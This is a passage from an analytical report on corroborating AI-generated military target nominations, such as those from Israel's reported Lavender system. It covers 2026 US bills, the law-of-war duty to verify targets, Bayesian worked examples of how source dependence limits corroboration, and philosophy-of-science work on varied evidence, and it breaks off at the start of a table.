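Among articles by military writers, the one in The Cove comes closest to requiring separate evidence. It describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's software at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer. Published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this situation, so the article drafts some procedures for units to try.

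In one proposal, the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful based on the verification that the unit holds "independent of the AI". That phrase could mean evidence that the software never used, or a human judgment on the evidence it did use. In another, the operator reads out where the recommendation's data came from, and a flag marks data that is from an ally or of unknown origin. The flag would not stop a strike, but it would require more paperwork and could trigger a review afterwards. A "second pair of eyes" rule would bring in a second authority for riskier strikes, but that person might read the same file as the first and so add no source. A lawyer who has 30 seconds can find out whether corroboration exists but has no time to obtain it.

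### American bills and directives

Of the American texts of 2026, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* comes closest to setting a number of sources, because it would in effect require one besides the software. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July. For five years after it became law, a commander or operator using an AI-enabled system would have to verify any target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

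The bill's wording is loose enough to let a determined officer avoid finding an independent second source. The phone records behind the nomination of the house are data, and no AI generated them, so the officer could argue that checking them again is enough. Even if "secondary" means that the data must be new, another intercept of the same phone would qualify. A summary that software wrote and a human edited might also qualify, because AI did not "exclusively" generate it. The bill has no test of independence and doesn't specify which claim about the target the second source must support.

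The bill's scope is also uncertain. It defines autonomous weapons but not AI-enabled systems, and a lawyer could dispute whether a bombing "involves" software that nominated the building months earlier. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the requirement as covering AI-generated targets in general, which seems to be what the sponsors intended. The bill sensibly exempts missile defence, since there is no time to look for an informant while a missile is in the air. A year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to report how far the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, but not how many mistaken nominations the second source had caught, so Congress would learn little about the rule's benefits.

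Senators concentrated on approval and records. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* covers software for "intelligence fusion or target recommendation". An under secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve such software in writing before troops used it. Commanders would need access to the information behind its important recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". But the official would approve the software once, as a category of use, without reviewing individual nominations.

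Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require a named, accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. It would also require records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, detailed enough for later review. A Senate panel approved a framework with similar record-keeping, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Good records could reveal that two supporting reports came from the same phone, but only after the strike.

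The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deals mainly with autonomous weapons. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for the first time to software that develops targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then be an obvious place for the Pentagon to add a rule requiring corroboration of the software's nominations.

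Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compared six Senate bills and both chambers' defence bills shortly before the House bill on second sources appeared. It found broad agreement on human judgment, training, testing, monitoring and a few outright bans. It also found that the bills concentrate on the decision to use force and do little about the risks AI introduces earlier, during target development, which is when analysts corroborate intelligence.

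### What a drafter has to decide

The two reported Israeli rules and the House bill leave many of the same questions open.

| Choice | Israel's target bank | Lavender before the war | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many sources | At least two | Two pieces of intelligence besides the prediction | One besides the software |
| Which disciplines | Not public | "Human-derived" | Any, if not exclusively AI-generated |
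| For which claim | The analyst's "findings" | Lavender's prediction | Not specified |
| Separate from which inputs | Not public | Not public | No requirement |
| How recent | Continuously updated | Not public | No requirement |
| Who certifies | A senior officer and a military lawyer validate the entry | Not public | The commander or operator |
| Who may waive it | Not public | Not public, though the requirement was halved | No waiver, but it lapses after five years |

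A two-source rule means little until its drafter defines what counts as a source. A score is calculated from other sources, so it should not count as one. Whether the data behind the score should count is harder to decide. A strict rule would require two sources besides the phone that led the software to the house. A looser rule would accept the phone as the first source and require one more. The strict rule protects better against a misleading phone, but it will also reject more real meeting places.

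An auditor can quickly check a requirement for two intelligence disciplines, but the rule would reject a second informant unconnected to the first, while accepting video from a drone that the phone's signal had guided to the house. A drafter could instead require that the sources have separate origins, and treat a difference in discipline as one piece of evidence that they do. Requiring a human informant would be stricter still, and would amount to a ban in places where an army has no informants.

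Both sources should support the claim that commanders meet in the house, because that claim makes it a target and is the most likely to be wrong. The house's location also needs support, but a photograph and a good map may be enough. If the rule doesn't specify which claim both sources must support, staff will tend to corroborate whatever is easiest to photograph.

The hardest requirement to write is that sources be separate from the software's inputs. The narrowest version excludes only the data that produced the nomination. A wider one also excludes the data that trained the software, but an army that pools all its intelligence may then have almost nothing left to use. Another problem is that the same program could misread two separate sources, such as intercepts from two phones. The Post reported that Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that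 Israeli software could not tell the code from talk about fruit. One workable compromise is to require at least one source that was collected after the nomination and that a human has examined in its original form.

The limit on how old intelligence can be should depend on the claim it supports. A building may serve the same purpose for months, so the informant's three-week-old report could still be useful evidence of what the house is for, but it is poor evidence that anyone is there tonight. A single limit for all sources would either exclude her report or allow outdated information about where people are.

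Whoever certifies the sources has to be able to see where they came from. In Israel, senior commanders who read the daily intelligence reports could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former senior official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew. Such a commander could certify in good faith that the sources were independent without any basis for saying so. An intelligence officer who has access to the original reports and is from outside the team that handled the nomination would be a better choice than an operator, whom the House bill would allow to certify.

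Waivers need the most care, because emergencies will happen and people are more likely to ignore a rule that has no lawful exception. One option is to let a named senior officer waive the requirement for a single target, with written reasons, and to exempt troops who are under fire. Elissa Slotkin's Senate bill has a stricter waiver for its limits on autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the defence secretary could waive those limits only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's error rate were no higher than a human operator's. A similar condition for machine nominations would require an army to measure its software's errors before relaxing the rule.

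The drafter should treat a general reduction in the number of required sources, like the one reported for Lavender, separately from waivers for single targets. A general reduction affects every later nomination, and it is most tempting at the start of a war, when nominations arrive fastest. The rule could let only a minister order such a reduction, make the order expire after a few days, and require staff to mark every file they approve under it so that someone can later look for the missing source.

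## Whether the law of war requires a second source

The law of war doesn't set a number of intelligence sources, so an army that halves its own source requirement in wartime, as Israel's reportedly did for Lavender, changes its policy but does not necessarily break the law. The law does require attackers to check their targets, however, and in some circumstances a proper check has to include a second source.

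### The duty to verify

The main rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. This is a duty of effort, so a commander who checked everything feasible and was still wrong has not broken the rule. One draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives, but Britain objected that this would be an unrealistic, absolute obligation, as Sari recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

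The drafters deliberately did not list the steps that verification involves. The Red Cross had proposed flexible wording so that each state could work out the details for its own forces. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) argues that states never really did so, and that military manuals still give commanders few criteria.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they still have a duty to verify targets. The Red Cross's study of customary law lists this duty among the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they sign a treaty. According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025), the United States accepts a customary obligation to take feasible precautions to verify targets (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war). Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information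 before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities.

Two other articles of the Protocol require attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a normally civilian building, such as a house, is not being used for military purposes. The house in the hypothetical case therefore starts out protected, whatever score the software gives it. The Pentagon also revised its manual in 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

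States disagree about how much doubt is too much. Sari collects several standards:

| Text | How sure an attacker must be |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| British manual | Only "substantial doubt" protects the target |
| Norwegian manual | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| French and Spanish manuals | Reasonable certainty |
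| American manual | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

If the house's score of 0.87 were calibrated, it would pass the Norwegian test but fail the Red Cross test, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic. But passing a test of certainty is not enough if staff could easily have checked further and did not. They have then failed to do everything feasible, even if the house was probably a meeting place.

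### What courts and manuals ask for

None of the judgments that Sari and Lubin discuss sets a required number of sources either. In the Strugar case, on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal looked for any credible intelligence of military targets there and found none. In the Karadžić case, appeal judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor called the duty "high but not absolute". It said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence but have some discretion over which resources to use.

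Denmark's manual comes closest to a two-source rule. Sari reports that, under this manual, the intelligence behind a target should include multiple and preferably independent types of information. This wording rules out relying on one type but leaves independence optional.

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. On that view, a commander may be able to rely on one source if it is the only one available, but may be wrong to stop at two if five are available. Some armed forces may have stricter rules in classified orders, but those would be national policy and would not bind other countries.

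### Proxies, and two ways to check them

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines what the duty means for software such as Lavender. The article uses press accounts of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that they are accurate, and divides verification into stages:

1. Decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, such as active members of an armed group.
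2. Choose a method of sorting individuals into those classes, such as analysts working alone or analysts with software.
3. Choose the features to sort by.
4. Sort the individuals, with an operator confirming or rejecting what the software proposes.
5. Identify and locate the person or object before the attack.

Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had mistaken the building for another one.

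The third stage is particularly troublesome because some features are the facts that make a target lawful, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, while others are proxies that only tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies. Lavender, used against fighters who wear no uniform, reportedly relied on weaker proxies that do not themselves make anyone a lawful target, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones.

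Software can combine weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten of a program's features has a 90% chance of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows eight has a 70% chance. But several features can come from one source. In the case of the house, the calls, contacts and location at night all come from one phone, and if that phone belongs to the shopkeeper, all three are misleading.

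According to Wolf, an operator can catch the software's mistakes in two ways. The first is to reread the data the software used. There are so many features that the operator probably cannot retrace the whole calculation in the time available, and will more realistically look at some of the data and judge whether the result seems right. The second is to check a feature the software has not used. In a simple example, officers reportedly checked that the targets Lavender nominated were male.

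Applying a new feature is closer to corroboration, but an operator can do it without a second source. If the software analysed only the pattern of calls, an analyst who listens to a recording and hears a woman's voice has applied a new feature, but the evidence still comes from the same phone. Conversely, a second source may only confirm a feature the software has already used, as when a neighbour says that a man keeps changing address. This would help if the address records were wrong, but not if the man were moving to escape the bombing. The best check would use a new source and a new feature, preferably the fact that makes the target lawful. For example, an informant might have seen the commanders meeting.

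### When a second source is feasible

The argument for a legal obligation is that the law requires doing everything feasible to verify targets, so staff must consult a second source if doing so is feasible and might reveal a mistake. Voss lists collecting intelligence from another discipline as a good practice for verifying targets. Whether it is also a duty in a given case depends on what "feasible" means.

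States commonly define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if the benefit of sparing civilians outweighs the military drawbacks of taking it. These can include delay, the need for extra analysts, risk to the army's own troops and the escape of lawful targets.

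Suppose a precaution halves the number of wrong nominations. If 20% of nominations are wrong, it prevents 20 mistakes in every 200. If 1% are wrong, it prevents one. The law might require the precaution in the first case but not in the second, even if it is equally burdensome in both. An army therefore needs to know how often its software is wrong, and Wolf treats measuring this as a precaution in its own right.

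Some people doubt that armies strike this balance fairly. Lubin cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who argued in 2016 that the Pentagon's manual gave military considerations absolute priority.

For a planned strike on the house, the comparison strongly favours a second source. The commanders have met there on several evenings and will probably return. Watching the house with a drone or finding another informant would take some flying hours and perhaps a week, and the meetings might move elsewhere in the meantime. But the army might learn that the phone is the shopkeeper's and avoid killing a family. Unless there is an urgent reason to strike tonight, staff have a legal duty to look for a second source.

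When a target is fleeting, the law probably does not require an attacker to wait for a second source. Suppose software identifies a truck as a rocket launcher four minutes before the truck will reach a tunnel, and the nearest drone is ten minutes away. Waiting for the drone would mean losing the launcher, and its rockets might kill people that night. The law would still require quick checks, such as having a person look at the original image and comparing the truck's position with the no-strike list of protected places.

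Staff who lack time may forgo a longer search, but the presumption of civilian status still applies. If the truck could just as well be carrying water pipes, the commander must not attack it. Wolf similarly accepts that a precaution may be omitted because it would hinder the operation, but only if the attack would still meet the law's minimum standard for distinguishing civilians from lawful targets.

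Few nominations from software like Lavender are as urgent as the truck, because a man who is at home tonight may well be at home next week. The more common obstacle to getting a second source is a shortage of drones, informants and analysts. Voss expects that in a large war many requests for intelligence will go unmet, and that only the highest-priority targets will get several collection assets. A second source would then be hardest to get when software was producing the most nominations.

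Human Rights Watch's answer to the excuse of lack of time also applies to an army that uses the shortage as an excuse, if the army nominated targets faster than it could check them. Sari also cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states must develop the means to gather the necessary information, as far as their resources allow.

Even where the law requires staff to look for a second source, it does not always forbid an attack if they fail to find one. The law lets them go ahead on a single source if it is good enough to remove the doubt, but a two-source rule would not.

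### Where corroboration fits

Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but breaks the duty to verify into four elements that apply to any attack. Staff gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that they are about to hit the target they assessed. The last element, which Sari calls individuation, matters because the duty concerns a particular person or object, not a class. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter article published by the Lieber Institute, Sari notes that someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

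Staff corroborate information mainly while gathering and assessing it. They obtain a second report and compare it with the first to judge how far to trust each. Sari places Denmark's requirement for multiple types of information in target development, when analysts build the target file, before the formal legal decision. Individuation, which means identifying the particular object to be struck, may need separate evidence, since an informant who confirms what a house is used for may be unable to point it out.

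The duty to verify a target also continues until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete verification. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves out.

### What commanders should ask

Commanders rarely see raw intelligence, so they have to verify targets largely by questioning the people who do. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, recommends four questions about any piece of intelligence. With possible answers for the house, they are:

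- What are the general weaknesses of this type of intelligence? (Phones change hands.)
- How accurate is this particular piece, and what is that judgment based on? (The call records are accurate, but nobody has confirmed who owns the phone.)
- What else could explain it? (The owner sells the fighters phone credit.)
- What other intelligence could support or disprove it? (An informant who knows the owner.)

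The second question could reveal that two reports share an origin, but only if the analyst knows where both came from. A commander relying on corroboration should ask about this directly.

Commanders also need to know what analysts mean by their words. Voss notes that under American intelligence agencies' standards, analysts can call something "likely" if it has a 55% chance of being true, while commanders speak of being "reasonably certain". An officer who hears that a house is "likely" a meeting place may think the case is stronger than it is.

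In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car in Kabul whose driver the military suspected of planning a suicide bombing. The strike cell told the officer responsible for approving the strike that it was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat, based on intelligence reports and the car's description, route and starting point. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Several pieces of evidence had fitted the theory of a bomber, but someone asking Voss's third question might have considered whether they fitted an aid worker's day equally well.

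### A duty of care for intelligence agencies

Article 57 binds those who plan or decide on an attack, but analysts in another agency may have collected and processed the intelligence months earlier, so even good questions from the planners may come too late. Lubin argues that the law therefore does not cover much of the analysts' work, and proposes extending Article 57 to hold states to the standard of a "reasonable intelligence agency", which current law does not require. Under this standard, a court or other reviewer would look at how well the agency had verified, debated and documented its conclusions. If careless work led to civilian deaths, the state would owe the victims compensation.

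One of Lubin's examples is an Israeli strike in November 2019 that killed a family of eight in Deir al-Balah, Gaza. The military had once listed the site as a target but had not reviewed whether Islamic Jihad still used it, and nobody had checked for civilians. A duty to keep intelligence current might have prevented this mistake, and it would have given the surviving relatives grounds for a claim. Having two sources at the time of the original listing would not have prevented the mistake.

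### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgment

The main objection to requiring a fixed number of sources is still that the number is arbitrary, because it ignores their quality. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that Sari describes, searches for enemy air-defence radars and dives onto them. It recognises a radar by its signal, and the same signal shows that the radar belongs to a class of lawful targets. One clear reading of that signal may be better evidence than two acquaintances who each say that a man often changes his phone. Sari rejects any fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage of the attack and the harm a mistake would do. The same reasoning counts against a fixed number of sources.

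The usual reply is that a flexible standard is very hard to enforce. In March 2017 American aircraft bombed a mosque complex near al-Jinah, in Syria, and killed 38 people, according to Lubin. Some members of the intelligence team knew that it was a religious site, but this information reached neither the no-strike list nor the officer who approved the attack. The American military's investigation found procedural errors but concluded that the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission disagreed. Both sides could make a case because the standard, "feasible", is so loose. If the law required two sources, an investigator could at least check whether the military had them.

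Lubin similarly argues for clearer standards, but wants a test of reasonableness rather than a required number of sources. A required number would not necessarily have saved the people in the mosque. Staff might have had two good sources for the militants' meeting they believed was taking place there and still not have known that the building was a mosque. Such a requirement is also easy to meet with two reports that share an origin.

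The choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment can depend on the target. The case for a fixed rule is strongest when software has nominated a person or an ordinary building from proxy features and the army has time to check. The first source is then weak, the presumption of civilian status applies, and Article 57 will usually require a search for more evidence anyway. Case-by-case judgment makes more sense for a radar that is transmitting or a launcher that is about to fire. A state could write this distinction into its own orders without a new treaty.

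## How much a second source adds, in numbers

An army choosing between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment needs to know how many mistakes a second source catches and how many real targets the army would miss by requiring one. Both numbers depend on how often the software is wrong, how often a source confirms true and false nominations, and how often the source only repeats information the software already had. This last factor matters more than the number of sources.

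### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are false. That 10% error rate matches the disputed figure for Lavender, but the other numbers here are invented. When staff check nominations against a source, they confirm 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The false confirmations come from errors such as mistaken informants and misread photographs.

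Before anyone consults a source, there are 900 true nominations to 100 false ones, which is odds of 9 to 1. The source confirms 810 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones, so the odds among confirmed nominations are 810 to 5, or 162 to 1. A quicker way to get there is to multiply the original 9 by 18, because the source is 18 times as likely to confirm a true nomination as a false one (90% divided by 5%). This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, written in terms of odds:

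odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

The rule also applies to a single nomination. If the house's score of 0.87 is calibrated, the odds that commanders meet there are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. If the report from the informant who served them tea has a likelihood ratio of 18, it raises the odds to about 120 to 1, a probability of 99%. The drone photograph would look the same whether or not commanders met inside, so its likelihood ratio on that claim is about 1.

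Checking only that a target is male, as officers reportedly did with some of Lavender's nominations, removes few false nominations. If all 900 true nominations and 90 of the 100 false ones were men, the check would reduce the share of false nominations only from 10% to 9.1% (90 of 990).

A source's failure to confirm a nomination is also evidence, but weaker than it may seem. In the example, the source fails to confirm 90 true nominations and 95 false ones, so almost half of the rejected nominations are real targets.

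### Two independent sources

With one independent source, 5 of the 815 approved nominations are false, or 0.6%. A second source confirms 90% of the 810 true nominations and 5% of the 5 false ones. That leaves 729 true nominations and, on average, 0.25 false ones, so the false share falls to about 0.03%. An army would approve about one false nomination for every 4,000 nominations the software made. Each source multiplies the odds that an approved nomination is true by 18, so two sources raise them from 9 to 1 to 2,916 to 1.

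Staff may multiply the two ratios only if the sources are independent given the truth about the target. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* credits this condition partly to a 1946 work by the philosopher C. I. Lewis.

Independent sources can agree most of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that two sources share an origin. In the example, the second source confirms 81.5% of all nominations. The share rises to 89.5% among those the first source has confirmed, because those are more likely to be true.

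Requiring the first source removes 95 false nominations and 90 genuine ones. Requiring the second removes fewer than 5 more false nominations and another 81 genuine ones, so the two together reject 171 of the 900 genuine nominations. The army gives up about 17 real targets for each additional mistake it avoids. That may well be worth it when a mistake means bombing a family's home, especially if staff can return to rejected nominations later.

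Much of the loss of genuine targets comes from consulting exactly two sources and requiring both to confirm. If staff consult a third source whenever the first two disagree, and approve when any two confirm, they reject only about 25 genuine targets, and the false share rises to just 0.08%. This requires more collection, because staff would need the third source for about 170 of the 1,000 nominations.

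Two sources that agree on an unusual detail can be much stronger evidence than two that give the same yes-or-no answer. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on evidence in court, considers two witnesses who tell the same odd story. Either one might have made it up, but two liars are very unlikely to invent the same story separately. The right comparison is between the probability of getting both testimonies if one side's account is true and the probability of getting both if the other side's account is true.

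Suppose two informants each say, without prompting, which of 20 houses the commanders use. If both are guessing at random, they will name the same house only one time in 20. But if one heard the story from the other, we would expect them to name the same house.

### When a source repeats what the software had

A friendly intelligence service may send a report that commanders meet in the house. The report looks like a second source, but the service may have relied on the same phone. Let d be the probability that a corroborating source merely repeats what the software used, in which case it always agrees with the nomination. The rest of the time it behaves like the independent source above. Its confirmation rates are then:

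- for true nominations, d + (1 − d) × 0.9
- for false nominations, d + (1 − d) × 0.05

At d = 0.1, the source confirms 91% of true nominations and 14.5% of false ones, and its likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 6.3. Staff approve about 834 nominations, of which 14.5 (1.7%) are false on average, nearly three times the share with an independent source. At d = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and 5.8% of approved nominations are false.

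A less independent source can look like an improvement from inside a headquarters. Approvals rise from 815 with an independent source to about 908 at d = 0.5, and staff reject half as many genuine targets. A commander who judged sources by how often they confirmed real targets would come to prefer the ones that repeat the software's data.

If staff require two sources but both share an origin, either both repeat the software's data or neither does. The formulas stay the same except that 0.9 and 0.05 are squared, becoming 0.81 and 0.0025. At d = 0.1, the false share is 1.4%, compared with 1.7% for one source. The second source rejects about 4 more false nominations and another 73 genuine ones. At d = 0.5, the second source slightly raises the false share, from 5.79% to 5.80%, because it rejects 4.7% of the remaining genuine nominations and only 4.5% of the remaining false ones.

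The common origin limits how far extra sources can reduce the false share of approvals. At d = 0.1, every source repeats the software's data for 10 of the 100 false nominations, so adding more sources of the same kind removes none of those 10. Even if the sources were perfect the rest of the time, staff would approve 10 false nominations among 910, or 1.1%. With the example's imperfect sources, adding a third raises the false share to 1.45%, and requiring ten to agree raises it to 2.6%, because each added source rejects more real targets but none of those 10 false nominations.

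The floor also follows from the likelihood ratio. Sources that share an origin will all confirm a false nomination with probability at least d and a true one with probability at most 1, so their combined ratio cannot exceed 1/d. At d = 0.1 the limit is 10, so a hundred agreeing reports from such sources are weaker evidence than one independent source with a ratio of 18.

The share of false targets rises because the sources repeat the software's data together. If each of two sources had its own, unrelated 10% chance of repeating that data, the share would be about 0.3% instead of 1.4%.

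An army with limited resources may therefore do better to check where its first source got its information than to look for a second. If checking cut d from 0.1 to 0.02, requiring one source would leave a false share of 0.8% and reject 88 genuine targets, compared with 1.4% and 154 when requiring two sources with a common origin at d = 0.1.

### When half the nominations are false

The share of nominations that are false usually rises if an army lowers the cut-off score or uses the software against an enemy it was not trained on. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 nominations are false. The odds that a nomination is correct then start at 1 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, but the sources' likelihood ratios stay the same.

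| Sources that must confirm | False share of approvals if 10% of nominations are false | The same if 50% are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| One, independent | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Two, independent | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| One, d = 0.1 | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Two with a common origin, d = 0.1 | 1.4% | 11.0% |
| One, d = 0.5 | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Two with a common origin, d = 0.5 | 5.8% | 35.6% |

Two independent sources still work well, but two that share an origin at d = 0.1 leave a false share of 11%, which is worse than the better software achieved with no corroboration. Getting the false share back to 0.6% would take a combined likelihood ratio of 162. Two independent sources provide 324, but sources with this common origin cannot provide more than 10, however many there are.

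A rule that worked with one version of the software can therefore fail with the next, even if the analysts and informants are just as good.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Philosophers of science call the general idea behind a two-source rule the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of one kind. The thesis has exceptions.

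*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compares two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two separate instruments. Whether any given instrument is reliable is unknown. A reliable instrument is always right, while an unreliable one, called a randomizer, gives positive reports at a fixed rate whatever the truth.

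In one of their cases, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random 20% of the time. The instruments look for a sign that is present 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, two positive reports from one instrument raise it to 80%, while one positive report from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%.

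This happens because the reports are also evidence about whether the instrument is reliable. The probability that it is reliable rises from 20% to 38% after the first positive report and to 76% after the second, because a randomizer would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time. In this model, a single instrument does better than two whenever (1 − a) × (1 − r) is more than one half, where a is the randomizer's rate of positive reports and r is the chance that an instrument is reliable. This requires both a and r to be below one half.

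In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects that unreliable sources in science seldom report at random. A researcher who runs the same flawed calculation twice will get the same wrong answer twice. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light because of a fault in its equipment, and repeating the measurement with the same equipment would not have persuaded anyone.

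Claveau therefore replaces the randomizer with a biased source, which always reports positive or always reports negative. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and two fully independent sources are always better than one source used twice. This version fits the house much better, because if the phone now belongs to the shopkeeper, each new intercept will point to the same wrong conclusion, and ten will be no better than one. The floor in the worked example exists for the same reason.

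When Claveau allows sources to be partly independent, a small increase in independence can again weaken the support for a hypothesis, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. A second positive report from such sources may mainly suggest that both always give positive reports, and no careful officer would approve an attack based on them anyway.

Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, disputes even these exceptions. Claveau's measure of partial independence produces impossible negative probabilities for some values. Landes uses a simpler measure, in which two sources share everything with some probability and are otherwise fully independent. Under this measure, Claveau's exceptions disappear, though those of Bovens and Hartmann remain. The formulas with d above have the same form as Landes's measure, and a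 lower d always makes a single source's confirmation worth more in them.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, describes an exception with more practical importance. It distinguishes between using different sources and checking different signs that a hypothesis is true. In one case, a single source is 75% likely to be reliable. It reports on signs that appear a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. If the source then reports a different sign, the probability drops to 67%.

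The drop comes from suspicion of the source. Each sign is uncommon even when the hypothesis is true, so a source that reports two of them starts to look biased. The probability that it is biased towards positive reports rises from 8% to 39% and then to 67%. An informant who reports armed guards at the house, then a delivery of radios, then a visit by a famous commander may deserve less trust with each report. Landes's objection does not apply here, because this case involves no partial independence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

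Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, use a more realistic model, in which good sources sometimes make mistakes and biased ones tend to give positive reports but don't always do so. The thesis still fails, but over a considerably smaller range of cases. In the worked example, their condition allows few exceptions. Suppose a good source confirms 90% of true nominations and 5% of false ones, and a biased source confirms all the true ones. Using the same source twice would be better only if the biased source confirmed fewer than about 5.6% of false nominations, and such a source would hardly be biased.

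These exceptions give an army little reason to accept sources that share an origin. Repetition helps in the case Bovens and Hartmann describe because it tests whether an instrument is producing noise. Repeated intercepts can show that the receiving equipment works, but they don't show who is carrying the phone.

### Reports that someone else has merged

A second report can still add information when it shares an origin with the first. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say a storm is coming. They may have heard the same weather forecast or two separate ones, and each forecast is right 80% of the time. The listener initially puts the chance of a storm at 50%, and raises it to 68% after hearing from Alex. Jessie's report raises it further, to 76% if both friends heard the same forecast and 82% if they heard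 different ones.

Jessie's report of the same forecast is useful because Alex might have misremembered it. But it can correct only mistakes in passing the forecast on, much as a second display at a command post could reveal a faulty chip but not a faulty satellite. Even if a thousand friends repeated that forecast, the listener's confidence could not rise above 80%, whereas two separate forecasts are enough to raise it higher.

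The problem becomes harder when the listener hears only from a third friend, Danny, who has spoken to Alex and Jessie. Upstream fusion is similar: someone combines several sources into one record before the analyst sees it. In the paper's model, Danny's report is worth the same to the listener whether Alex and Jessie heard one forecast or two. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the model cannot determine how much to discount a merged report for shared origins, and that the model's user has to supply the discount.

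That overstates the problem a little, because the result depends on how Danny combines the two reports. In the paper's numbers, the chance that Danny predicts a storm rises by 20 percentage points for each friend who predicts one. If Danny instead predicted a storm only when both friends did, the model would again give 76% for one forecast and 82% for two. But the listener would have to know both Danny's method and where Alex and Jessie got their information, and a one-line prediction includes neither. An analyst who sees only a merged summary of the intelligence on a house has the same problem.

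People may not discount a second report that shares evidence with the first, even when they could. Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people without special training failed to appreciate how much such reports overlap.

### The numbers that are missing

An army would need four values to do this calculation for a real system: its software's rate of false nominations, the rates at which its sources confirm true and false nominations, and d. The disputed 10% figure for Lavender is at best a rough guide to the rate of false nominations. No military seems to have published the other three values, or how many genuine targets it rejected for lack of a second source, though some may have classified estimates.

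Some of these gaps matter more than others. If one independent source confirmed 80% of true nominations instead of 90%, the false share would rise only from 0.6% to 0.7%. If it confirmed 10% of false nominations instead of 5%, the share would double to 1.2%. A wrong assumption about d can change the result far more. Staff who assumed two sources were independent would expect a false share of 0.03%, but if the sources shared an origin and d were only 0.1, the actual share would be about 40 times as high.

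## How sources lose their independence before an analyst compares them

A source can repeat information that the software has already used, or that another source has already reported, in at least six ways. Most involve no obvious mistake by anyone. The table applies them to the house in the hypothetical town, which software nominated from one phone's records.

| Route | What goes in | What the analyst sees |
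|---|---|---|
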